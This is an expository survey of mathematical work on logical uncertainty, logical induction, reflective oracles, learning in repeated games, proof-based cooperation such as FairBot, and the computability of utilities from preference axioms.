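### True statements with probability zero

If a program has run for a trillion steps without halting, a reasoner might become more confident that it never will. It seems reasonable to ask that this confidence approach 1 whenever the program runs forever. More generally, we might ask the same for every true Π₁ statement as more examples confirm it.

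In 2013, Will Sawin and Demski proved a theorem about computable probabilities that converge and have some plausible coherence properties. If the probabilities of all true Π₁ statements converge to 1, some short true Π₂ statements end up with arbitrarily low probabilities. *New report* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, summarises the theorem.

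When the limiting beliefs are fully coherent, we can see why from statements of the form "program i halts on every input". If such a statement is false, the program runs forever on some particular input. "Program i runs forever on this input" is then a true Π₁ statement, so its probability converges to 1, and the probability that the program halts on every input converges to 0.

If the reasoner's probability for every true statement of this form had a limit above 0, then program i would halt on every input exactly when there is a positive fraction q and a stage after which the estimates never fall below q. This condition is Σ₂, so the set of programs that halt on every input would be Σ₂ too. But that set is Π₂ and not Δ₂, so it can't be Σ₂. Some program therefore halts on every input even though the reasoner's probability that it does converges to 0.

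Demski's prior avoids this because its probabilities don't approach 1 for every true Π₁ statement. If a program runs forever but the axioms don't prove that it does, the claim that it halts is consistent with the axioms and keeps a positive probability. Garrabrant and colleagues cite Sawin and Demski's work as showing that another prior, proposed by Marcus Hutter and others in 2013, has no computable approximation.

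### Probabilities for statements about probabilities

Some sentences are about the reasoner's own beliefs. Alfred Tarski proved that arithmetic can't define which of its own sentences are true, because one could then write a sentence that is true exactly if it is not true. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes a "loophole" in this theorem found by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. They add a symbol for the reasoner's probabilities to the language, and require for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

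if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The reasoner therefore knows its own probabilities to any accuracy, but not exactly. This inexactness avoids the paradox. Let G be the sentence "P(G) is below 1/2". If P(G) were below 1/2, the reasoner would be certain of this, and so certain of G. If P(G) were above 1/2, it would be certain that G is false. Both cases contradict the assumed value of P(G), so P(G) is exactly 1/2. The rule only makes the reasoner certain that P(G) lies in every small interval around 1/2, so it can remain unsure whether P(G) is slightly below 1/2.

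The existence proof uses an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem. For each coherent P, let F(P) be the set of coherent assignments that are certain of every true bound of the form a < P(φ) < b. This set is convex, and it is nonempty because we can always interpret the new symbol as P itself. The theorem gives a P that belongs to F(P), which is what the rule requires.

The proof gives no method for finding this P, and P can't be computable because it is coherent over arithmetic. But any violation of the rule or of coherence can be detected in finite time. The rule is violated when P(φ) lies strictly between a and b but the corresponding sentence has probability below 1, and close enough approximations are sufficient to confirm both facts. The suitable assignments therefore form an effectively closed set, as neutral measures do, and the leftmost-branch argument gives a limit-computable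 one.

### Beliefs on the way to the limit

Convergence to a coherent P does not constrain the beliefs at any finite stage. Suppose a program f returns one number for each input. An approximation could give probability 1 to both "f(7) = 0" and "f(7) = 1" until it has run f on 7, and still be coherent in the limit.

Conditioning on each new theorem can also go wrong. Suppose A has probability 1/2, and so do many other statements, all independent of A and of each other. Learning that A implies one of them rules out the cases where A is true and the other is false, so the probability of A falls to 1/3. A second such implication lowers it to 1/5, and ten lower it to 1/1025, although none of them is evidence that A is false. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* uses this effect to show that someone who chooses which implications to prove can push a statement's probability arbitrarily far up or down.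 Sam Eisenstat later found a prior and an update rule that prevent this and still converge to a coherent distribution. His prior, described in *An Untrollable Mathematician*, samples sentences as Demski's does but checks only their propositional consistency, which depends only on how "and", "or" and "not" combine them.

*Inductive Coherence* instead adds a condition on the approximations themselves. Call a sequence of sentences quickly computable if a program writes down the n-th one in time polynomial in n. The estimates at stage n must meet three requirements:

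- The probability of a contradiction goes to 0.
- If each sentence in a quickly computable sequence provably implies the next, the probability of the n-th sentence at stage n converges.
- Take any three quickly computable sequences. If, for each n, the axioms prove that exactly one of the three n-th sentences is true, the probabilities of these sentences at stage n add up to 1 in the limit.

So if a fast program lists only theorems, the probability of the n-th theorem at stage n goes to 1, however long its proof is. The variant of Demski's prior that draws programs meets all three requirements. But Garrabrant and colleagues had no reason to expect that an approximation of this kind would give each possible value of a distant digit of π a probability of 10%.

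### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

Logical induction, which came out later in 2016, gets this and many other properties from a single requirement. It treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true, and a price of 0.3 on day n means anyone can buy or sell shares in φ for 30 cents that day. A slow theorem prover publishes results over time. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

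A trader is a program that outputs a trading strategy each day. The strategy gives the number of shares to buy or sell as a continuous function of the prices up to and including that day. A trader is efficiently computable if it outputs its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

We value a trader's holdings on day n under every assignment of true or false to sentences that is propositionally consistent with the theorems published by then. A trader exploits the market if these values, over all days and all such assignments, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

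A trader can profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten shares of ψ at 30 cents each, for a total of $5. Once the prover publishes "φ or ψ", the holdings are worth at least $10 under every remaining marking. If the prices never changed, the trader could repeat this forever.

The criterion relaxes the requirement, used in a classical argument for probability theory, that a rational bettor never accept bets that together guarantee a loss. That requirement is too strong for a limited reasoner, because anyone who knows a theorem the reasoner doesn't can arrange such bets.

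Garrabrant and colleagues derive the properties of the prices from the traders who would otherwise exploit them:

- Prices converge. If the price of φ kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.
- The limiting prices are coherent.
- If a fast program lists only theorems, the price of the n-th theorem on day n goes to 1.
- If the digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the n-th digit is a 7" on day n goes to 10 cents.
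- If the axioms don't refute φ, its limiting price is above 0. Otherwise a trader could buy one share when the price fell below 1/2, another below 1/4 and so on, at a total cost of at most $1, and the possible payoff would have no limit.

For the last reason, the price of an unprovable truth such as "this program never halts" stays below $1. So Sawin and Demski's theorem does not rule out a logical inductor, just as it does not rule out Demski's prior. The inductor still learns not to expect the program to halt soon. For any computable function f, the price on day n of "the program halts within f(n) steps" goes to 0 as n grows.

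The limiting prices also contain a universal prior. If the language includes an infinite list of yes-or-no symbols that the axioms never mention, the prices of statements about these symbols give a probability distribution over binary sequences. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) states that this distribution dominates Solomonoff's prior M. Unlike M, it also gives positive probability to sequences that encode complete extensions of Peano arithmetic.

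*Math for AI safety* (2026) turns to logical induction because agents that act on proofs ignore partial evidence. FairBot, for example, cooperates only if it can prove that the other player will, so having almost enough evidence has the same effect as having none. A logical inductor instead assigns a probability to each unproved statement.

### How the algorithm sets prices

The algorithm first lists the traders. Because no algorithm can tell which programs run in polynomial time, it lists every pair of a program and a polynomial, and stops each program after the number of steps its polynomial allows. If the program hasn't produced a valid strategy by then, it makes no trade that day. The list includes every efficient trader.

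Next, the algorithm gives each trader a budget of b dollars. Before a trade, it finds the worst possible loss under the markings that are still consistent with the published theorems. Only finitely many sentences are involved, so there are finitely many cases to check. If a trader has $3 left in some case and could lose $12 in it, the algorithm cuts the trade to a quarter of its size. A trader that exploits the market has limited losses, so some budget is large enough never to restrict it. Since no algorithm can find that budget in general, the algorithm runs a separate copy of each trader for every b = 1, 2, 3, …

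It then combines all the copies into one large trader, in which the copy of trader k with budget b has weight 2^−(k+b). Only the first n traders take part on day n. For each of them, all budgets above some computable size have no effect, so those copies make identical trades and the algorithm can add up their weights in one step. All the copies together can lose at most

Σ b · 2^−(k+b) = $2.

If any single copy made unlimited profits, the combined trader would too.

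Finally, the algorithm looks for prices at which the combined trader gains almost nothing. If the trader's strategy for the day involves m sentences, we can define a map that raises each price by the number of shares the trader would buy at the current prices, or lowers it by the number it would sell, and cuts off the result at 0 and 1. This map is continuous and sends the cube [0,1]ᵐ to itself, so by Brouwer's theorem it has a fixed point. If the trader buys shares of φ at the fixed point, the price of φ must be 1, and if it sells them, the price must be 0. The trader can't gain anything by buying at $1 and selling at $0, whichever sentences are true.

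The algorithm goes through all lists of m fractions between 0 and 1 and takes the first one at which the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars under every marking of the m sentences. It can check each list because there are 2ᵐ markings and the gain under each is a fraction it can calculate exactly. It doesn't need to find the fixed point, which may be irrational. As in the search for approximate fixed points, Brouwer's theorem is needed only to prove that the search ends. The gain under each marking varies continuously with the prices and is at most 0 at the fixed point, so there are fractions near the fixed point at which every gain is at most 2⁻ⁿ.

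The combined trader gains less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1 over all days, so it doesn't exploit the market. Therefore, no efficient trader does.

The traders' strategies must be continuous for this to work. If a sentence χ is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents, a trader that buys χ below 50 cents and sells it otherwise makes a profit at every price. A continuous strategy that goes from buying to selling must do neither at some price in between. For a sequence of such sentences, one for each day, the prices converge to 50 cents.

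*Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) considers a related problem from the trader's side, where one fixed strategy must profit in every admitted market. The market in which a strategy fails may depend on that strategy, whereas a logical inductor produces a single sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit. This is possible because the efficient traders form a computable list, and because exploitation means making unlimited profit from limited losses.

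### A market with one sentence

Suppose that on day 5 the combined strategy involves only one sentence, with price p. One part of the strategy always buys half a share and another part sells p² shares, so the trader buys 1/2 − p² shares in total. It gains (1/2 − p²)(1 − p) if the sentence is true and (p² − 1/2)p if it is false. Both are 0 at p = 1/√2, or about 0.707, which is not a fraction. The search accepts the first price at which neither gain is above 2⁻⁵, or about 0.031:

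| Price | Gain if true | Gain if false | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | No |
| 1/2 | 0.125 | −0.125 | No |
| 1/3 | 0.259 | −0.130 | No |
| 2/3 | 0.019 | −0.037 | Yes |

On day 10, when the limit is 1/1024, the same strategy would give a price of 12/17. If the strategy instead bought half a share whatever the price and never sold, the price on day 5 would have to be at least 15/16.

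### What an inductor can't compute

Each day's prices are computable, but the limiting prices are coherent and therefore only limit computable. So no computable bound exists on how long all the prices take to settle, or even on how long the prices of theorems take. Suppose an algorithm could compute, for every sentence φ and every ε, a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε if φ is a theorem. We could then decide whether any φ is a theorem by running two searches in parallel, one for a proof of φ and the other for an ε and a day after the computed one on which the price is at most 1 − ε. If φ isn't a theorem, its limiting price is below 1, so the second search succeeds. One of the searches would therefore always end with the right answer, which is impossible because no algorithm can decide which sentences of arithmetic are theorems.

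The paper gives no definite running time because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions, but it is certainly enormous. With 20 sentences and prices in whole cents, there are about 10⁴⁰ possible price lists, and the algorithm has to check each one against up to a million markings. A better search might help, but approximating Brouwer fixed points is PPAD-complete in general, so nobody knows a fast method for all cases. The algorithm also can't be directed at a question someone needs answered, such as a particular conjecture.

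A more basic objection is that the criterion barely constrains the prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on finitely many days turns a logical inductor into another logical inductor. A market that prices every sentence at 50 cents for the first billion days and then switches to the algorithm's prices therefore also meets the criterion. This makes the criterion too weak to define good reasoning for an agent with a deadline.

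The algorithm does better than its criterion requires, because its construction limits what each trader can win. The combined trader gains less than $1, and the copies other than trader k's copy with budget b lose at most $2 in total, so trader k with budget b gains at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For the tenth trader with a budget of $1, this limit is $6,144. If that trader could make ten cents on each day that some pattern was mispriced, there would be at most 61,440 such days, though they could come at any time. For the hundredth trader with the same budget, the limit is about 8 × 10³⁰ dollars.

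The choice of polynomial time matters less than it may seem. According to *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, if we keep only a sufficiently sparse set of an inductor's days, and keep the same days for the prover, the result is an inductor against exponential-time traders. The guarantee is stronger only because more time passes between one set of prices and the next.

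*Bounded Oracle Induction* rebuilds the algorithm with a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. Each trader spreads one dollar over the possible worlds, and so does the market. If the trader put 20 cents on the true world and the market put 10 cents on it, the trader gets back $2. As before, a trader with limited running time can't exploit the market. Whether the market has all the other properties of a logical inductor depends on a conjecture that the post does not prove.

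## Can an agent predict other agents as powerful as itself?

Logical induction protects a reasoner from traders that use much less computing time than it does. But a player in a game may face opponents as powerful as itself that are also trying to predict it. If two programs each simulate the other before they move, neither simulation ever finishes. Game theorists usually avoid this regress by assuming the players are already in a Nash equilibrium, but this doesn't explain how players who start with different beliefs would reach one.

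In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players in an infinitely repeated game can learn to predict each other if each player's prior over the others' strategies contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability to the strategies they actually use. Each player sees every past action, updates by Bayes' rule and always plays a best reply to its current beliefs. Under these conditions, for any ε > 0, play comes within ε of an ε-Nash equilibrium after finitely many rounds with probability one. As with Solomonoff induction, a prior that dominates the truth eventually predicts well, and best replies to accurate predictions are close to an equilibrium.

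The theorem requires each player's best reply to be among the strategies that the others consider possible. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies with this property.

Some small classes of strategies contain a best reply to any belief about which of their members the opponent is playing. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes one for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Strategy number t cooperates until round t or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. A player who is nearly sure that the opponent will defect from round 100 does best to defect from round 99, which is strategy number 99. But if we add tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, some best replies are outside the class.

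### Why best replies fall outside the class

John Nachbar and William Zame proved in 1996 that in many repeated games with discounting, including the prisoner's dilemma, some computable strategy has no computable best reply. An agent limited to computable strategies therefore can't always play a best reply to an opponent with the same limit.

A simplified game illustrates the problem. In each round a player chooses left or right at no cost, and the opponent decides whether to pay the player a dollar. Choosing left in round n is a guess that program n outputs 0, and choosing right is a guess that it outputs 1. The opponent runs more and more programs for longer and longer. It pays in every round until a program's output contradicts a guess the player has already made, and then it never pays again.

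A best reply must guess correctly for every program that outputs 0 or 1, since some sequence of guesses is correct for all of them. If an algorithm computed a best reply, we could write a program D that works out the algorithm's guess about D and outputs the other number. The guess about D would then be wrong, so no algorithm can compute a best reply.

With discounting, a player who knows the opponent's program can still compute a nearly best reply. But a player who considers every computable strategy possible needs a prior that dominates them all, and no computable prior does.

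Nachbar also proved an impossibility result that doesn't depend on computability. It applies to games such as matching pennies, where a predictable player loses. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, state it as four conditions that no class of strategies can meet together:

- Learnability: each player learns to predict the others' actions.
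- Caution and symmetry: the class stays the same under simple changes to its strategies, such as swapping the names of the actions.
- Purity: for some fixed ε > 0, every random strategy in the class has a deterministic counterpart in the class that takes only actions to which the random one gives a probability above ε.
- Consistency: each player always has a nearly best reply in the class.

To see the conflict, suppose the player who wants the coins to match has a deterministic best reply s. By symmetry, the opponent's class contains a strategy that predicts which side s will show and shows the other. Against this opponent, s loses every round. But by learnability, the first player learns to predict the opponent, and a best reply would then win nearly every round. So s isn't a best reply. By purity, the argument also covers random strategies.

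### Oracles for questions about themselves

In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles. A reflective oracle takes questions about machines that can flip coins and can call the same oracle. Each question consists of a machine T, an input x and a fraction p, and asks whether T outputs 1 on x with probability greater than p. The oracle may answer at random, but it must follow two rules:

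- If T outputs 1 with probability above p, the answer is always yes.
- If T outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p, the answer is always no.

Suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and runs forever with probability 0.2. The oracle must answer yes for p below 0.3 and no for p above 0.5, but it can give either answer in between. Fallenstein and her coauthors also required the answer to switch at a single point q, from yes for every p below q to no for every p above it. A machine can find q to any accuracy by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. If we treat q as the probability that T outputs 1, the oracle in effect divides the remaining 0.2 between the two outputs, so their probabilities sum to 1.

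We can try to defeat the oracle with a machine that queries it on whether the machine's own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let r be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. If r is below 1/2, this probability is above 1/2, and the first rule requires the oracle to answer yes, so r = 1. If r is above 1/2, the second rule requires it to answer no, so r = 0. Both cases are contradictions, so r must be 1/2. If the threshold is 1/3 instead, the same reasoning gives r = 2/3.

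### Finding a reflective oracle

No list of cases shows that one oracle can satisfy all these demands at once. The existence proof therefore uses an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem. Wyeth and colleagues give it in detail. A point in the space assigns an answer probability to every question and an output probability to every machine at every stage of its computation. A map F then adjusts both:

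- If a machine is about to flip a coin, F gives it the average of the two output probabilities that could follow.
- If it is about to call the oracle, F takes the average weighted by the oracle's current answer probabilities.
- For each question, F sets the answer to yes or no according to the machine's current output probability, and allows every answer probability if there is a tie.

Because of the ties, F(x) is a convex set and the graph of F is closed. Kakutani's theorem then gives a point that belongs to its own set of adjustments, and the answer probabilities at this point form a reflective oracle.

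Leike and colleagues observe that the original proof is nonconstructive and uses the axiom of choice. They construct a limit-computable reflective oracle with a search. At stage k, the search fills in a table of answer probabilities for the first k questions, using only multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. It then runs each machine for k steps and rejects the table if the resulting output probabilities already violate a rule. To allow for rounding, the search slightly lowers the probability of each answer during these runs. If k = 3 and the table gives yes a probability of 5/8, for example, the machine receives yes with probability 9/16 and no with probability 5/16, and the run stops with the remaining probability of 1/8.

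A table at stage k + 1 must stay within 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹ of the previous one on the old questions. If no acceptable table extends the current one, the search backtracks. Each stage has finitely many possible tables, so by the same leftmost-branch argument as before, the search eventually settles on one table for each stage, and the answer probabilities converge to a reflective oracle.

Leike and colleagues call this proof constructive, but the search could run out of tables if no reflective oracle existed. They rule this out by citing the existence theorem and rounding the oracle it provides. The algorithm is explicit, but the proof that it works still depends on a fixed point. We can at least avoid the axiom of choice, because the claim that a particular program converges to a reflective oracle is a statement of arithmetic. Any such statement that we can prove with the axiom holds in Gödel's universe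 L, which has the same whole numbers, so we can also prove it without the axiom.

### Why it isn't a halting oracle

Leike and colleagues prove that no single machine can solve the halting problem regardless of which reflective oracle it uses, even though a reflective oracle gives definite information about what machines output.

Suppose a machine with access to the oracle O could decide halting questions. Because O is limit-computable, a machine could then calculate O's answer probabilities to any accuracy. We could build a machine that calculates, to within 1/3, the probability that O says yes when asked whether this same machine outputs 1 more than half the time. The machine outputs 0 if the result is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. Since it never acts at random, O must answer yes with certainty or no with certainty, but the machine then does the opposite, which is a contradiction. Randomising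 O's answer avoided this problem for the earlier contrary machine, which received only the random answer, but it doesn't help here because this machine calculates the probability behind the answer.

Some reflective oracles solve the halting problem. An oracle may give any answer to questions about a machine that never halts on any input, so its answers for input n could record whether program n halts. Wyeth and colleagues use this freedom to show that every probability measure is computable with some reflective oracle.

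The weakest reflective oracles are comparable in power to neutral measures. The acceptable sequences of tables form an effectively closed set, so a consistent assignment of true or false to every sentence of arithmetic is enough to compute one of them. Conversely, the answer probabilities of any reflective oracle are enough to compute such an assignment, because they correctly guess the output of every program that outputs 0 or 1.

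### What Bayesian players can do with one

Players that share a reflective oracle can compute exact best replies. Suppose action α is worth 0.7 to a player and action β is worth 0.4. A machine with the oracle can output 1 with probability (0.7 − 0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.65. The player asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2 and takes α if the answer is yes. If the two actions are tied, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may give either answer, but both actions are then best replies.

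If the oracle is limit computable, so are the action probabilities of this exactly optimal policy. For exactly optimal AIXI, the known upper bound is one level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy. The oracle helps because it lets the policy randomise between tied actions. A deterministic optimal policy also always exists, but the oracle is typically not enough to compute it.

The players also need a prior that covers the whole class. Ordinary oracles can't provide one, because no level of the arithmetical hierarchy has its own universal forecaster. Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that with a reflective oracle, some mixture ξ belongs to the class and dominates every member of it.

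We can test this with a machine S that checks whether ξ gives the next symbol a probability above 1/2 of being 1, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. S belongs to the class, so ξ's total log loss on S's output exceeds S's own by at most a fixed number of bits, say 1,000. Whenever ξ's probability isn't 1/2, S's next symbol is certain and ξ loses at least one bit. On average, this can happen at most 1,000 times. At all other times, ξ gives each symbol a probability of exactly 1/2, so S has no prediction to contradict.

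Leike concludes in his thesis that a Bayesian agent over this class has a grain of truth even when its environment contains other Bayesian agents of equal power. Nachbar's result does not apply to the class because the class violates purity. It contains a contrary strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle for machine t's action and takes the other one. Every deterministic strategy in the class comes from some machine t on the list, so in round t it takes an action to which the contrary strategy gives zero probability.

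Dean Foster and Peyton Young had found another obstacle. If we add a small random real number to each payoff in matching pennies, then with probability one no rational player is ever exactly indifferent, so nobody randomises and the players can't learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that the class is countable and doesn't allow arbitrary real numbers as payoffs. The oracle can also influence the mixture enough to make two actions exactly equal in value.

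Kalai and Lehrer's theorem therefore applies to a known, computable, infinitely repeated game. Leike and colleagues had stated this in 2016, but they thought every player must know that the others are Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues show that players don't need this knowledge and supply the missing proof. In matching pennies, players who care almost entirely about the current round end up showing each side about half the time, although nothing in Bayesian decision theory requires them to randomise.

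### When the players don't know the game

If the players must also learn the rules, a grain of truth is no longer enough. Leike and colleagues describe two Bayesian players who don't know that they are playing matching pennies, or even that they have an opponent. One repeats heads, heads, tails forever and wins two-thirds of the rounds by matching. The other always shows heads and wins one-third. Either could win every round by adapting to the other, but neither experiments, because each has the kind of pessimistic prior that can trap AIXI in an inferior policy.

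Thompson sampling solves this by making players explore. A player draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment over one effective horizon, and then draws again. If all players do this, then for every ε > 0, the probability that each is playing an ε-best response converges to 1. This holds for every computable game, including those with one long sequence of different moves instead of repeated rounds. With a limit-computable oracle, the strategies are limit computable.

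The players learn only about situations they reach, so they might play poorly in an unfamiliar one. By contrast, players who know the game and each other's programs can use the oracle to play an equilibrium that is optimal after every possible history.

The 2016 construction used binary oracles and wrote each action as a string of bits. Wyeth and colleagues let machines output any symbol from a finite set. For three actions, the oracle needs three crossover points, which must add up to 1 to be probabilities. Wyeth and colleagues prove that such oracles exist and that some are limit computable. They also give symbols types, so one oracle can serve both the environment and players with different sets of actions.

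The result on Thompson sampling requires prior weights that sum to 1 and are computable with the oracle. Solomonoff-style weights sum to less than 1, so sampling from them may never produce an environment, and nobody knows how to use the oracle to fix this. Wyeth and colleagues also ask whether there are very different solutions to the grain of truth problem, and whether any incomputable measure is computable with every reflective oracle.

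The most doubtful assumption is that all players use the same oracle. Different reflective oracles can fill in missing probabilities differently, and a player's guarantees cover only opponents whose strategies are computable with its own oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find a shared oracle hard to justify for separate players, but more reasonable for one agent that predicts itself.

### Learning part of a pattern

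Kusum applies reflective oracles to a problem in ordinary prediction. Suppose every second bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the other bits follow no computable rule. Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved that Solomonoff's prior M can fail to learn this pattern, although normalised M learns it.

The mixture ξ also learns to predict the repeated bits. A machine with the oracle can compute a forecaster that predicts each repeated bit with certainty and uses ξ's probabilities for all the others, so ξ dominates this forecaster. The two differ only on the repeated bits. If the forecaster's description is 50 bits long, ξ's total loss on the repeated bits is therefore at most 50 bits, whatever the other bits are. This means ξ can give a repeated bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 50 times.

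### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI treats its policy as separate from the environment it learns about. An embedded agent is part of the world it predicts, so its hypotheses cover its own actions as well as its observations. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops a theory of such agents with a Solomonoff-style prior over whole universes.

This changes how an agent may act when it meets a copy of itself. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Defecting scores higher whatever the copy does. But an embedded agent that treats its choice as evidence about the copy's choice compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. Philosophers disagree about whether this is rational, since the agent's choice doesn't cause the copy to cooperate.

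A universal prior links an agent to others like it. If a policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, and so does an environment containing a copy of it, describing both together may take only slightly more than 1,000 bits. The prior therefore gives the pair far more weight than it would if the two were independent. The paper proves that such links can be arbitrarily strong for every universal machine.

It also introduces a second kind of oracle, which answers questions only about the predictions of one universal mixture. That mixture leaves out the probability of machines that stop producing output, whereas a reflective oracle redistributes it arbitrarily. However, all agents must share one prior, and each can call the oracle only a bounded number of times per action, so agents can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

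A fixed point argument shows that this oracle exists. The search that finds a limit-computable reflective oracle doesn't directly work here, because it relies on detecting every wrong answer in finite time. To confirm that the new mixture gives a bit a probability below p, we may have to know that some machine will never print another bit.

Embedded agents with a grain of truth converge to a subjective equilibrium, in which each agent acts optimally given its own beliefs and observes nothing that contradicts them. This guarantee is weak when agents don't know the rewards. In that case, any deterministic policies in any game form a subjective equilibrium under some beliefs, because agents can believe that actions they haven't tried would have arbitrarily bad results.

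A related agent, Self-AIXI, looks one step ahead and uses predictions of its own later behaviour instead of planning further. In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues showed that it converges to fully optimal planning under a technical condition, and conjectured that this condition holds for all reasonable classes of hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* refutes this conjecture. For every fixed planning horizon, some universal machine and computable environment prevent the agent from ever converging to a best reply. The agent does converge if the horizon keeps growing.

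### Cooperation by proof

The players so far learn about each other by watching each other's actions. A program that can read its opponent's code can also try to prove what the opponent will do. Mihály Bárász, Christiano and colleagues studied such programs in 2014. Their FairBot plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. It cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise.

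Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although it might seem that they would wait for each other forever. The proof uses Löb's theorem, by which the axioms prove a sentence φ whenever they prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true". Let φ be "both FairBots cooperate". If φ is provable, each FairBot has the proof it needs, so both cooperate. The axioms prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem they also prove φ.

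A program that searched for proofs without limit would run forever if there was none to find. But if both programs' moves depend only on what is provable about each other's moves, a short calculation gives the outcome. Starting at level 0, it counts a statement as provable at each level if the statement was true at all lower levels, so everything counts as provable at level 0. After finitely many levels the moves stop changing, and the final moves are the ones the ideal programs make.

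The table shows FairBot's move first, with C for cooperate and D for defect. DefectBot always defects. The contrary program defects if there is a proof that FairBot will cooperate, and otherwise cooperates.

| Level | Two FairBots | FairBot and DefectBot | FairBot and the contrary program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C, C | C, D | C, D |
| 1 | C, C | D, D | D, D |
| 2 and above | C, C | D, D | D, C |

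A statement can be true without being provable, so the contrary program causes no paradox here and needs no coin flips. The program cooperates, but the axioms don't prove that it will, so FairBot defects.

FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, since the axioms prove only true statements. But it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it misses the higher payoff from defecting. Bárász and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which defects in this case but still cooperates with FairBot and copies of itself.

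Andrew Critch showed that programs with limited resources can still cooperate. His version of FairBot searches all proofs up to a certain length for one that its opponent cooperates, and defects if it finds none, so it always halts. Critch proved a bounded form of Löb's theorem, which implies that two such programs cooperate when their limits are large enough, even if the limits differ. Neither has to simulate the other's long search, because a much shorter proof establishes how that search will end.

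## Do the axioms of rational preference yield a computable utility and probability?

Representation theorems start from an agent's judgements, such as which gambles it prefers or which events it finds more likely. If these judgements obey certain axioms, some assignment of utilities or probabilities reproduces them. An agent can satisfy every axiom of rational preference and still have utilities that no algorithm can compute. But if an algorithm can confirm each of the agent's strict preferences, then an algorithm can also compute the agent's utilities.

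### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known theorem of this kind in the 1940s. A gamble is a probability distribution over outcomes, and αP + (1 − α)R is the gamble that gives P with probability α and R otherwise. The theorem has four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if R is at least as good as Q, and Q as good as P, then R is at least as good as P.
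- Independence: if Q is better than P, then αQ + (1 − α)R is better than αP + (1 − α)R for every gamble R and every α above 0.
- Continuity: if P is worse than Q and Q is worse than R, then some mixture of P and R is worse than Q and another is better than Q.

For gambles with finitely many outcomes, an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value of u. The function is unique once we fix the utilities of two outcomes that the agent doesn't rank equally. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives a proof in the proof-checking language Lean, but a computer-checked proof need not be constructive.

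The usual proof starts with a gamble R and a better gamble S, and assigns them utilities 0 and 1. For any gamble P between them, the agent is indifferent between P and the mixture (1 − α)R + αS for exactly one number α, which becomes the utility of P. This α is the point that separates the values that make the mixture worse than P from those that make it better. By the continuity axiom, the mixture at this point is neither worse nor better than P. The proof shows that the point exists but doesn't give a method for computing it.

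The axioms alone can't provide a method for computing utilities. Suppose an agent can win a car, a bicycle or nothing. It assigns a utility of 1 to the car, 0 to winning nothing, and the sum over halting programs, which is not computable, to the bicycle. This agent maximises expected utility, so it satisfies all four axioms. Changing the scale doesn't help, because if the three rescaled utilities were computable, we could compute the sum from them.

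### Finding the utility of a bicycle

Suppose that whenever the agent strictly prefers one gamble to another, an algorithm can confirm this in finite time. The algorithm can't generally confirm that the agent is indifferent, just as no algorithm can generally confirm that two real numbers are equal.

Suppose the bicycle is worth exactly a 5/8 chance of the car. The obvious way to find this value is by repeated halving. The agent prefers the bicycle to a 1/2 chance of the car, but prefers a 3/4 chance to the bicycle. The algorithm next compares the bicycle with a 5/8 chance. The agent is indifferent between these, so the algorithm waits forever for a preference.

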